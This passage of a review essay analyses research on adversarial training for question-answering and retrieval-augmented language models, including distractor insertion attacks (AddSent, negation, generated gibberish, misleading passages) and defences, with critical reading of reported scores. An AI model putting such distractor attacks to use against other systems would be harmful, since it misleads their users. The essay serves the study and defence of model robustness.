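On SQuAD 2.0, both searches eliminated the 2.22-point loss of the even mixture. It is less certain that they improved on the baseline, because the gains were only 0.42 and 0.24 points. Maharana and Bansal calculate a p-value of 0.014 for the larger gain by resampling the test questions, but this doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. If scores vary as much as they did across NVIDIA's five ELECTRA runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.14, a 0.24-point gain could easily be luck.

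AutoAugment's gain on NewsQA was larger in F1, at 2.07 points, but exact match rose by only 0.20. The model's answers overlapped more with the reference answers, but few more of them matched exactly. NewsQA is also the dataset on which the even mixture caused no clear loss, so the search had none to reverse.

The biggest gains were on questions from other datasets. BayesAugment raised F1 by 4.0 points on NewsQA and 5.0 on TriviaQA for models trained on SQuAD, and by 1.5 to 2.2 points in the three languages. AutoAugment did better than BayesAugment within a dataset but worse across datasets. Maharana and Bansal suggest that AutoAugment's limit of three sub-policies suits performance within a dataset, while transfer to other datasets benefits from the wider mixtures BayesAugment can produce.

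### Better attacks or fewer of them?

AutoAugment's policy for SQuAD used AddSentDiverse with probability 0.2, InvalidateAnswer with 0.4 and AddAnswerPosition with 0.2, all without rephrasing. Since the program picks one of the three for each question, the chance that a question gains an attacked partner is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2}{3} \approx 0.27.$$

Attacked examples therefore made up about 21% of this training set, compared with about half with the even mixture. The search changed both the amount and the kind of attacked data, and the smaller amount might have preserved ordinary accuracy. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Wang and Bansal's older model lost 1.2 points with 20% attacked data. A direct test would apply the even mixture with the same overall probability of 0.27, but the paper doesn't include one.

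It is harder to tell how much adversarial data BayesAugment added. Its policy for SQuAD gave InvalidateAnswer a probability of 1, PerturbAnswer 0.61, AddSentDiverse 0.29 and everything else 0. If the program chose evenly among the twelve options, it would usually add nothing, and only 16% of questions would gain an adversarial version. But Maharana and Bansal write that adding nothing is relatively unlikely, and in their appendix they report a one-to-one ratio of original to adversarial examples for another BayesAugment policy. If the SQuAD policy had the same ratio, the loss in ordinary accuracy disappeared without any reduction in adversarial data, which would be much better evidence that the kind of attack matters.

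Another missing control is a set of randomly chosen policies. The even mixture is only one policy, and it may be an unusually bad one. If most policies caused no loss, the search would have contributed little. *Text AutoAugment* (2021) made this comparison for text classification, using small edits to the text, and found that searched policies beat random ones by 1.92%. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with distractors.

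### Accurate models and robust models

A model that escapes the trade-off has to be both robust and accurate on ordinary questions. Maharana and Bansal don't report both adversarial and ordinary SQuAD scores for any model trained with a searched policy. They report ordinary SQuAD scores but no adversarial scores for the models tuned to SQuAD, and adversarial but not ordinary SQuAD scores for the models tuned to TriviaQA, NewsQA and the three languages.

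The available adversarial scores are good. Averaged over the five attacks other than InvalidateAnswer, the baseline scored 59.1 F1, while the model trained on the even mixture scored 73.0, the one tuned to TriviaQA 72.6 and the one tuned to NewsQA 70.8. The paper gives no adversarial scores for undefended models on SQuAD 1.1, so there is no baseline for the language models. But the policy tuned to TriviaQA used all twelve attacks and combinations, which makes it similar to the even mixture, so it may have reduced ordinary SQuAD accuracy just as much.

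The narrow policy tuned to NewsQA gives a more encouraging result. It used only AddSentDiverse and PerturbAnswer, alone and together, and AddAnswerPosition combined with PerturbAnswer, yet the model scored 77.13 under AddKSentDiverse, which the policy left out. The model trained on the even mixture scored 79.44. The mixtures tuned to SQuAD were narrow too, and both contained AddSentDiverse, so those models probably also resist some distractors. They may be weak against PerturbQuestion, which neither mixture included.

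The InvalidateAnswer scores are hard to interpret. The model should always abstain, so F1 and exact match should be identical, yet the paper reports 90.18 F1 and 78.25 exact match for the model tuned to NewsQA. That model's policy excluded InvalidateAnswer, and two other models trained without it scored only about 71 F1. Either the test set contained some answerable questions or the figures include a mistake.

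The appendix comes closest to reporting both robustness and ordinary accuracy for a single model. The SQuAD-trained model tuned to NewsQA beat the baseline on both attacked and unaltered NewsQA passages. But it had never trained on NewsQA, so it had no accuracy from such training to lose. Any loss would appear on SQuAD, where the paper gives no score for this model. Running the six attacks on the saved SQuAD models would have shown whether robustness came with a loss of ordinary accuracy, without further training.

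### The development score as the reward

The missing scores matter more because the reward counts only unaltered questions. The search can select a policy that adds few attacks, or only mild ones, without making the model robust. It could even set every probability to 0 and continue training on the original questions. Avoiding a loss under this reward is therefore little evidence that a model can become robust without losing ordinary accuracy.

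A reward could include both goals. If a share $p$ of future inputs will be attacked, the search could maximise

$$(1 - p)\,\text{Acc} + p\,\text{Adv},$$

where Acc and Adv are ordinary and adversarial F1. The searches for SQuAD amount to setting $p = 0$. Repeating them for several values of $p$ would show how much ordinary accuracy each extra point of robustness costs when the mixture is as good as possible.

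Using the development score can also lead to overfitting, because the winning policy may have won partly by luck. If 100 policies were all exactly as good as the baseline, and chance moved each score with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, as in NVIDIA's runs, the best of them would still beat the baseline by about 0.35 points on average. BayesAugment gained 0.54 points on the SQuAD validation questions. Maharana and Bansal then tuned the learning rate and other settings over 32 more trials, which could have raised the score further by chance.

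They guarded against this by reporting results on separate test questions. BayesAugment's SQuAD gain shrank from 0.54 to 0.24 there, and AutoAugment's NewsQA gain from 3.77 to 2.07. But in seven of the eleven comparisons of a searched policy with the baseline, the gain was larger on the test set, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the results as a whole. The check is a little weaker for SQuAD because, unless the random split of the development set kept each passage in a single half, the search was rewarded on many of the passages used in the final test.

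The gains on other datasets also depend on labelled questions from those datasets. Maharana and Bansal present the method as useful when only a small development set is available. They had roughly 600 questions or fewer for the reward in Russian and Turkish, but used 10,000 for TriviaQA. Someone with 10,000 labelled questions could train on them directly, and Maharana and Bansal don't compare the two uses.

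### Cartographic inoculation

Another approach is to choose individual examples, regardless of the type of attack. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) adapted Liu and colleagues' method, inoculation by fine-tuning. They selected the few hundred attacked examples with dataset cartography, a 2020 technique that sorts examples by how a model's performance on them changes during training.

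Their attacked dataset has 1,787 questions from the AddOneSent test set. By their count, 728 of the passages contain a distractor, and the rest are unaltered. The model is ELECTRA-small, trained on SQuAD for three epochs. They train it on the attacked dataset for five further epochs and record the F1 of its answer to each question in every epoch. If $f_{i,e}$ is the score on question $i$ in epoch $e$, and $\bar f_i$ is the average over the five epochs, the question's ambiguity is the variance

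$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{e=1}^{5}\big(f_{i,e} - \bar f_i\big)^2.$$

A question that the model always gets right or always gets entirely wrong has a variance of 0. A question that it answers correctly in three epochs and wrongly in two has a variance of 0.24, the highest possible if every answer scores 0 or 1. Chen and Tanrikulu take the $N$ questions with the highest variance and train the original SQuAD model on them for one epoch.

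They compared this with choosing questions at random and with choosing randomly among the 728 that have distractors. They also tested each model on a version of the attacked dataset with the sentences of each passage shuffled, so that the distractor was no longer always last. These are the F1 scores of the best model from each method:

| Examples added | SQuAD | Attacked | Attacked and shuffled | TriviaQA |
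|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.32 | 71.02 | 69.05 | 49.84 |
| 700 at random | 84.24 | 81.33 | 73.93 | 48.00 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.32 | 82.13 | 75.73 | 45.35 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.61 | 83.38 | 76.03 | 46.90 |

Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that their method improves robustness with less damage to ordinary and out-of-domain accuracy than either alternative. Their scores support this only for the comparison with the distractors-only method. Choosing ambiguous examples lowered scores more than random selection did, by 2.7 points against 2.1 on SQuAD and 2.9 against 1.8 on TriviaQA. It also improved adversarial F1 more, so the gain for each point lost on SQuAD was similar, at 4.6 points compared with 5.0 for random selection.

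The number of distractors may explain this better than ambiguity does. A random sample of 700 questions would include about 285 with distractors and 415 unaltered ones, which should help preserve ordinary accuracy. The set in which every question had a distractor caused the largest loss. Many of the ambiguous questions also have distractors, though the paper doesn't report how many. A fair test of ambiguity would match both the number of examples and the share with distractors.

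The adversarial scores are also doubtful because Chen and Tanrikulu took the added examples from the same 1,787 questions they used for testing, and they mention no held-out portion. After training on the 500 most ambiguous questions, the model answered about 237 more of the 1,787 exactly right than before. That whole gain could come from questions it had just trained on. Choosing ambiguous questions makes the problem worse, because a model is most likely to get these wrong before training and right afterwards. The shuffled test has the same flaw because it uses the same questions. TriviaQA uses different questions, and there the method did worse than random selection.

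The three methods gained 10.3 to 12.4 points when the distractor came last, but only 4.9 to 7.0 when the sentences were shuffled. Shuffling removed about half of the gain even though the questions were familiar, which suggests that all three models had partly learned to discount the end of the passage. Selecting ambiguous examples did not prevent this, presumably because their distractors still came at the end.

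### Choosing the hardest examples

Examples can also be chosen by difficulty. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) compared randomly chosen attacks with ones that a search program had found to mislead the model. The attacks replace words in the passage with synonyms. For question answering, they used BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They measured robust accuracy, the share of questions that RoBERTa-large answered correctly under every swap they tried.

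| Attacked examples added | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 50.0 | 1× |
| One random version per question | 85.6 | 52.2 | 2× |
| Twelve random versions per question | 85.8 | 63.0 | 13× |
| One searched version per question | 85.8 | 62.3 | 63× |
| New searched versions at every step | 86.5 | 68.7 | 216× |

One version found by search protected the model about as well as twelve random ones, but the search took far more computation. Every model was tested for both robustness and ordinary accuracy, and none lost accuracy on ordinary examples. Even the last method, which attacked half of every training batch, gained two points on them. Attacking half the training examples therefore does not necessarily lower ordinary accuracy. This may not hold for distractors, because they exploit overstability, while synonym swaps exploit oversensitivity.

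Later work applies selection to language models that answer from passages supplied by a search system. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 2 four versions of each training question. One had only a passage containing the answer, and the others added an irrelevant passage, a related passage without the answer, or a passage with a false answer. At each step, the method trains on the version the model handles worst and penalises large differences in performance between the best and worst versions. It mostly chose the versions with the related passage or the false answer.

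When given only the correct passage, the model trained with selection scored 87.15 F1, compared with 85.47 for a model trained on all four versions and 80.31 for one trained only on correct passages. Selection may not fully explain the model's higher score, because the method also trains it to identify the type of misleading passage, and no experiment removes only the selection step. The 5-point gain from using all four versions may be partly due to longer training, since that model saw four times as many examples. A model trained on one randomly chosen passage per question scored 80.10, no better than the one trained only on correct passages.

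Selecting hard examples did reduce accuracy in some of the tests in Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*. They instruct a model to abstain if a passage doesn't answer the question, and then measure how likely it is to answer anyway from an irrelevant passage $p$. For a question $q$, the distracting effect is

$$1 - P(\text{abstain} \mid q, p).$$

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions with the most distracting passages they could find or generate. On new questions from the same dataset, the model scored 49.4% overall, compared with about 47% after training on ordinary search results. But when the right passage was present, it scored 59.8%, compared with 62.4% and 63.2% after training on two kinds of ordinary search results. The overall gain came from questions without the right passage, where the model had to answer from memory.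 Half of the hard training examples lacked the right passage by design, so the lower score when it was present may come from how often it was missing in training and not from the difficulty of the distractors.

Careful selection may also matter less than the effort it takes would suggest. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, trained models on passages chosen in several ways and averaged exact match over four datasets. With Llama 2 7B, choosing randomly from the search results scored 41.1, and the best selection rule, which took the top result, scored 41.7. With Llama 3 8B, the scores were 48.3 and 49.2. Ding and colleagues argue that sophisticated training loses its value as models improve. Their averages support this for special training losses, one of which helped Llama 2 considerably and Llama 3 hardly at all, but not for the choice of passages, where random selection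 was already within a point of the best rule with Llama 2.

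## Changing how the model is trained

Researchers can also change the training procedure instead of choosing better adversarial examples. Several such methods raised scores under attack with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, most of them protected against distractors much less than training on distractors does.

### Small changes to word vectors

A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. Word-vector adversarial training shifts these vectors slightly in the direction that most harms the model's answer, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. The shifted vectors usually don't match real words, so nobody has to write an attack or check its grammar.

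Let $x$ be the vectors for a passage and question, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Training aims for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} L(x + r,\, y;\, \theta) \Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any shift $r$ of size at most $\epsilon$ can cause, and the outer minimum finds the weights that keep this worst loss low. Finding the worst shift exactly would take too long, so most methods follow the gradient $g$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

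$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x, y; \theta).$$

Suppose $x$ has only two numbers, the gradient is (3, 4) and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so $r$ is (0.06, 0.08), and the loss rises by about 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. A shift of the same size at right angles to the gradient, such as (0.08, −0.06), would barely change the loss. Cohen, Simai and Shaham point out in *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) that a random shift of a long vector is almost always close to a right angle to the gradient, so random noise is a much weaker attack.

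In 2019, Ziqing Yang and colleagues applied this one-step method to BERT in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*. They trained on each example and its shifted version together, with shifts about 1% of the size of the input vectors. Ordinary F1 on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 88.7 to 90.2 for BERT-base and from 91.4 to 92.2 for BERT-large.

Protection against AddSent hardly improved. Their best BERT-large model scored 63.5 F1 under AddSent, up from 61.0, while its ordinary F1 rose from 91.4 to 92.4. These gains cut ordinary error by about 12% but AddSent error by only 6%. They concluded that the AddSent gain came mostly from better general performance.

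The gain in ordinary accuracy may have come from better handling of rare words. On SQuAD 2.0, F1 rose by 0.9 points where fewer than 1% of the words were rare and by 2.2 points where more than 5% were. Yang's group suggests that the shifts refine the vectors of rare words, which ordinary training seldom adjusts. Better vectors for rare words would do little against distractors, which exploit overstability.

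The best model also trained on unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions without their labels. For these, the model only had to keep its prediction the same when the vectors shifted. This raised BERT-large's F1 by a further 0.2 points but did not improve BERT-base's. The result is only weak evidence on whether unlabelled data can remove the loss in ordinary accuracy, because ordinary accuracy had not fallen here.

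### Larger gains against AddSent

Later versions of the method did better against AddSent. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) used RoBERTa-base with two gradient steps and averaged results over four runs. Standard adversarial training on word vectors raised F1 from 91.5 to 92.1 on ordinary SQuAD 1.1 and from 59.7 to 63.2 on AddSent.

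Their own variant, PQAT, applies one shift to every occurrence of a word in the passage and another to every occurrence in the question. In "An igneous rock is a rock that crystallizes from what?", both uses of "rock" shift together, separately from "rock" in the passage. PQAT reached 92.3 on ordinary questions and 64.7 on AddSent. It also raised RoBERTa-base's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by 1.6 points, so training a model to withstand worst-case changes does not by itself lower ordinary accuracy. Training on Maharana and Bansal's written attacks had lowered the same model's score there by 2.3 points.

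Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the shifts to pretraining, when BERT learns to fill in missing words in Wikipedia. Their method, ALUM, minimises

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{r} L\big(f(x + r),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises the model for changing its prediction when the vectors shift. They used it for the second half of a million training steps and then fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD in the ordinary way. It scored 90.8 F1 on ordinary questions and 60.4 on AddSent. A BERT-base with ordinary pretraining for about the same length of time scored 89.6 and 56.2.

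They suggest that pretraining may reconcile robustness and accuracy because, like robust self-training, it uses unlabelled text. The comparison doesn't test this, since both models learned from the same Wikipedia text. It does show that the shifts helped more than longer training alone did.

Some of these AddSent gains are larger than general improvement would explain. Across Miller and colleagues' models, each extra point of ordinary F1 came with about 1.5 points under AddSent. At that rate, standard word-vector training would have added 0.9 points for RoBERTa-base instead of 3.5, and ALUM would have added 1.8 instead of 4.2. The models vary a lot around this trend, but the extra gain is probably real. Even so, all these models scored about 28 to 30 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary questions. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports a similar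 limit for models that rank or grade texts: training on shifted vectors did not reliably protect them against inserted content.

### Turning shifted vectors into text

A separate group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, used gradients to write distractors. Their program attacks the current model, adds the results to the training data and repeats:

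1. It inserts ten artificial vectors between two sentences of a passage. Each is a weighted average of real word vectors, $\sum_j w_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the vector of word $j$ and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The program chooses from at most 200 words, mostly related to the question and passage.
2. It holds the model fixed and adjusts the weights for up to 200 steps. The aim is to make the model look for its answer inside the inserted vectors and give the true answer a lower probability. An extra term makes the inserted vectors resemble the question in some cases and differ from it in others.
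3. At each position it keeps the word with the largest weight. If "lighter" has a weight of 0.6 and "heavier" 0.3, it writes "lighter".
4. It puts the ten words into the passage and adds the example to the training set, with the original answer still correct.
5. It retrains the model on the enlarged set and attacks the new model, for up to five rounds. Each round attacks a random 5% of the training examples.

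The resulting text is gibberish. For example, one passage explains that air played no role in the phlogiston theory of combustion. The program inserted "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality" into it to attack ERNIE 2.0, Baidu's pretrained model, and the model answered "lighter quality".

Liu and colleagues tested the retrained models on AddSent, AddAny and three attacks of their own. AddAnyExtend is AddAny with a wider vocabulary. AddAnsCtx repeats the sentence containing the answer, with the answer deleted. AddNegAns adds a negative statement with a fake answer, in the way that "I like this book" might become "I do not like this movie". They also trained each model on SQuAD plus Wang and Bansal's AddSentDiverse examples. The scores are F1:

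| Model and added training data | AddSent | AddAny | AddAnyExtend | AddAnsCtx | AddNegAns | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QANet, none | 48.0 | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 83.3 |
| QANet, generated text | 49.2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 79.3 | 82.1 |
| QANet, AddSentDiverse | 73.4 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 74.5 | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| BERT-base, none | 49.9 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 69.9 | 88.4 |
| BERT-base, generated text | 57.2 | 83.5 | 70.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 87.9 |
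| BERT-base, AddSentDiverse | 80.4 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 | 88.3 |
| BERT-large, none | 60.2 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT-large, generated text | 63.1 | 88.3 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 90.4 |
| BERT-large, AddSentDiverse | 86.3 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 90.4 |
| ERNIE 2.0, none | 64.8 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 86.8 | 89.1 | 92.5 |
| ERNIE 2.0, generated text | 70.8 | 92.0 | 79.6 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 92.5 |
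| ERNIE 2.0, AddSentDiverse | 89.1 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 |

The paper's claim that its method does not sacrifice ordinary performance is nearly right. QANet lost 1.2 points, BERT-base 0.5 and BERT-large 0.2, while ERNIE 2.0 lost none.

In the AddSentDiverse rows, the same added data lowered QANet's accuracy on ordinary questions by 2.6 points but BERT-base's by only 0.1, although BERT-base gained 30.5 points against AddSent. This fits the view that the loss occurs in models that are too small or have too little information. QANet is smaller than BERT and lacks its pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Among the three pretrained models, however, the larger ones were no better at avoiding the loss, which suggests that pretraining matters more than size. It is unclear why Maharana and Bansal's RoBERTa-base, also pretrained, lost more, but their mixture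 of attacks and the option to abstain are possible reasons.

The method was meant to protect against attacks in general, but the gains depended on how closely an attack resembled the program's generated text. They were largest, at 12 to 36 points, on AddAny, whose word strings look much like the program's own. On AddSent's grammatical sentences they were 1.2 to 7.3 points, and QANet did slightly worse on AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns. The models may have learned, in part, to ignore gibberish.

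### Robustness hidden by abstaining

Training on unanswerable questions might also help against distractors, because SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions closely resemble the text without matching it. Tran and colleagues tested this in 2023 by attacking the models they had trained on SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 with a version of AddOneSent. These are the F1 scores on attacked questions, all of which had answers:

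| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, unable to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 often abstained under attack instead of giving the distractor's answer, which made them look less robust than they were. The attack changed RoBERTa's response from a right answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of questions, and to a wrong answer on only 8.0%. When RoBERTa was trained on SQuAD 1.1 instead, the attack changed a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5%.

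When Tran and colleagues made the SQuAD 2.0 models answer every question, the models regained their accuracy on ordinary answerable questions and scored 4.6 to 7.2 points higher under attack than the SQuAD 1.1 models. Training on tens of thousands of questions written to mislead had therefore made the models more robust without making them worse at finding answers. Studies of human-written adversarial questions also found that adding them to the original data did little harm.

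The advantage carried over to five other datasets. Without the option to abstain, the SQuAD 2.0 models averaged 42.3 F1 under attack, compared with 39.3 for the SQuAD 1.1 models, but scored 0.8 points lower on the unaltered questions.

Removing the option to abstain only makes sense when every question has an answer. The models had also learned a shortcut for deciding when to abstain. Tran and colleagues built distractors by inserting "not" before an adjective in the question, as in "base64 choice is typically left not independent". RoBERTa's F1 fell from 78.1 to 21.0, and it abstained on most of the questions it newly failed. It seems to have abstained because the sentence most like the question contradicted it, regardless of what was in the rest of the passage.

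### A revised loss and a second answer

Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, tried to correct this behaviour during training. Extractive models give each position $k$ in the input a start score $s_k$ and an end score $e_k$, and the span from $i$ to $j$ scores $s_i + e_j$. Training usually converts the start scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and does the same for the end scores. An unanswerable question has no correct position, so training usually treats a special marker at the beginning of the input as the correct one.

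The new method spreads the target evenly over all $n$ positions when a question is unanswerable. It also adds a tagging loss, which judges each position separately:

$$L_{\text{tag}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[ y_k \log \sigma(s_k) + (1 - y_k) \log\big(1 - \sigma(s_k)\big) \Big], \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 at the start of a correct answer and 0 elsewhere, and the loss includes a matching sum over the end scores. All the scores can now be low at once, and the model abstains when its best span score is negative.

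The even target might seem to work against this by pushing low scores up. Tran and Kretchmar weight the usual loss twice as heavily as the tagging loss, so on an unanswerable question the gradient for a start score is

$$\sigma(s_k) + 2\Big(p_k - \frac{1}{n}\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to position $k$. If $s_k$ is zero or more, the first term is at least 0.5. The second is above $-2/n$, or about −0.005 for their inputs of 384 positions. The gradient is therefore positive, and training pushes the score down.

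They also gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, false answer, and counted both answers as correct during training. To find the false answer, they ran ten models trained on SQuAD 2.0 on each question with ten unrelated passages, and chose the most common prediction that differed enough from the true answer. ChatGPT turned this prediction into a statement, which they added to the original passage. For example, one question asks which General Assembly resolution made genocide a prosecutable act in 1948. The original passage gives the Genocide Convention as the answer, and the added sentence gives "Resolution 46/3".

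The scores below are average F1 for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT after training on SQuAD 2.0. Both attacks use answerable questions.

| Training | Ordinary, answerable | Ordinary, unanswerable | AddOneSent | Negation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 83.3 | 76.1 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| Revised loss only | 80.7 | 79.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| Revised loss and second answers | 78.4 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

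The second answers provided all the protection, and the revised loss alone made the models slightly weaker under attack. The revised loss mainly helped with a different kind of unanswerable question, created by a program that paired questions with passages that did not answer them.

With the full method, Tran and Kretchmar's model lost 4.9 points on answerable questions and gained 5.0 on unanswerable ones. They report that the method preserves ordinary accuracy because the average over both kinds of question went from 79.7 to 79.8, but a user whose questions nearly all have answers would notice the loss. Welbl and colleagues' BERT-large had almost the same loss and gain after training on altered questions.

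The result is clearer on SQuAD 1.1, where models can't abstain. Adding second answers without the tagging loss raised average F1 under AddOneSent from 66.7 to 73.8 and lowered ordinary F1 only from 90.5 to 90.3. The models can't have gained this protection by learning to ignore inserted sentences, because training rewarded them for finding answers there. They may have learned to judge each sentence separately. But the same training rewards a model for extracting false statements that do answer the question, so it shouldn't be expected to help when an attacker inserts such statements.

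### Fine-tuning language models in 2026

Cohen and colleagues tested adversarial training on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that writes its answers instead of marking spans. They fine-tuned it on only 200 SQuAD examples. FreeLB and SMART are two earlier word-vector methods, and NEFTune adds random noise to the vectors. For their own method, GPT-5.2 wrote variants of each training example that kept its meaning, for instance with typing errors, and the model trained on whichever variant gave it the highest loss. The scores are exact match:

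| Training | Ordinary | Swapped words | Words replaced by sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.92 | 32.44 | 47.28 |
| NEFTune | 59.72 | 32.72 | 48.08 |
| FreeLB | 57.00 | 31.64 | 44.04 |
| SMART | 52.64 | 28.44 | 40.52 |
| Worst of the written variants | 59.84 | 35.08 | 52.20 |

FreeLB and SMART lowered both ordinary accuracy and robustness here, although word-vector training had helped BERT and RoBERTa. The small training set might be the reason, but FreeLB raised F1 from 68.1 to 76.6 on questions about tweets, where a larger Llama model also had only 200 examples. Results from classification tasks also count against that explanation, since word-vector training generally raised ordinary accuracy most when data was scarcest, though these shifts are far milder than distractors. The written variants raised ordinary accuracy about as much as random noise did and protected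 much better than noise against swapped words and sound-alikes, though neither test involves distractors.

Fact-checking numerical claims is closer to the distractor problem, because a small change to a number can make a true claim false. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to confirm a claim's wording without checking it against the evidence. Models that were also fine-tuned on altered claims did at least as well on true claims that had been made false as on unaltered claims. A model with 0.6 billion parameters beat GPT-5.4 Pro by at least 14 points on the altered claims, but GPT-5.4 Pro had not been trained on the task. The result suggests that the right training examples can matter more than model size for detecting small changes.

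### The cost in computation

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table compares their changes in F1 on SQuAD 1.1, using AddOneSent for the second answers and AddSent for the rest.

| Method | Extra computation | Ordinary | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-vector training, RoBERTa-base | about twice the training time | +0.6 | +3.5 |
| ALUM, BERT-base | ten days of pretraining on 16 graphics cards, done once | +1.2 | +4.2 |
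| Generated text, BERT-base | up to 200 attack steps per example, and up to five retrainings | −0.5 | +7.3 |
| Second answers, average of three models | ten additional models, and ChatGPT to write the statements | −0.2 | +7.1 |
| AddSentDiverse, BERT-base | 25% more training examples | −0.1 | +30.5 |

For generated text, 200 steps on 5% of the examples take as much computation as ten passes through the training set, so five rounds could take the equivalent of fifty passes. Second answers take less computation. Training one of Tran and Kretchmar's models took about 150 minutes on a single graphics card, so the ten additional models would need roughly a day if each took as long.

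Simple augmentation required the fewest resources and was by far the most effective method against AddSent, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy for BERT-base. The more resource-intensive methods make sense mainly when the attack is unknown. Generated text protected BERT-base better than AddSentDiverse did, by 9.5 points against AddAnyExtend and 3.4 against AddNegAns. Liu and colleagues also combined the two kinds of data, which gave every model its best average over the five attacks. BERT-base averaged 79.1 with both, 75.4 with AddSentDiverse alone and 73.0 with generated text alone. The combination lowered ordinary F1 by 0.5 to 0.6 points for the three pretrained models and by 2.5 for QANet.

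## Language models that answer from retrieved passages

Each SQuAD question comes with a passage about the right subject, but many newer systems have to find the text themselves. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search system retrieves passages from a large collection such as Wikipedia and adds them to the prompt of a large language model, which writes an answer. These passages may be irrelevant or contain false or misleading statements. Developers can prepare the model for this by fine-tuning it on mixtures of good and bad passages, which is a form of adversarial augmentation.

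Unlike BiDAF, a large language model can also answer many questions from what it learned in pretraining. It can therefore resist a misleading passage by ignoring all the passages, but this works only when what it learned is correct. Training on bad passages could reduce the model's ordinary accuracy, both when every passage is good and when a correct passage contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

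### Distracting passages without special training

Amiraz and colleagues ran a test much like AddSent on seven language models from 2024, without fine-tuning them. Each model answered Natural Questions with only the right passage in the prompt, and then with a distracting passage next to it. They classed a distracting passage as hard if its distracting effect, the model's probability of answering from it instead of abstaining, was above 0.8, and as weak if it was below 0.2. Accuracy is the percentage of replies that contain the correct answer, and the last two columns give the points lost when a distracting passage joined the right one:

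| Model | Accuracy with the right passage alone | Loss with a hard distracting passage | Loss with a weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Hard passages lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, compared with almost 29 points of F1 for the 2017 models under AddOneSent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because the accuracy measure counts a reply as correct even if it names a wrong answer alongside the right one. Larger models did somewhat better. The three smallest each lost more than 11 points and the largest lost 5.9, but Llama 3.1 8B lost only 6.7 with about a ninth as many parameters as the largest.

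One question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage, which another language model wrote, describes it as a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". This is another case of overstability, because the model accepted a claim that the passage denied.

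A search system can return distracting passages that nobody wrote to mislead a model, because it selects text that resembles the question. AddSent's distractors work because they resemble the question too. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the top irrelevant passages even more distracting. Better search finds the right passage more often, but the irrelevant passages it ranks highly are more likely to mislead the model that reads them. Passages that distracted one of the seven models also tended to distract the others, much as AddSent's sentences transferred between models in 2017.

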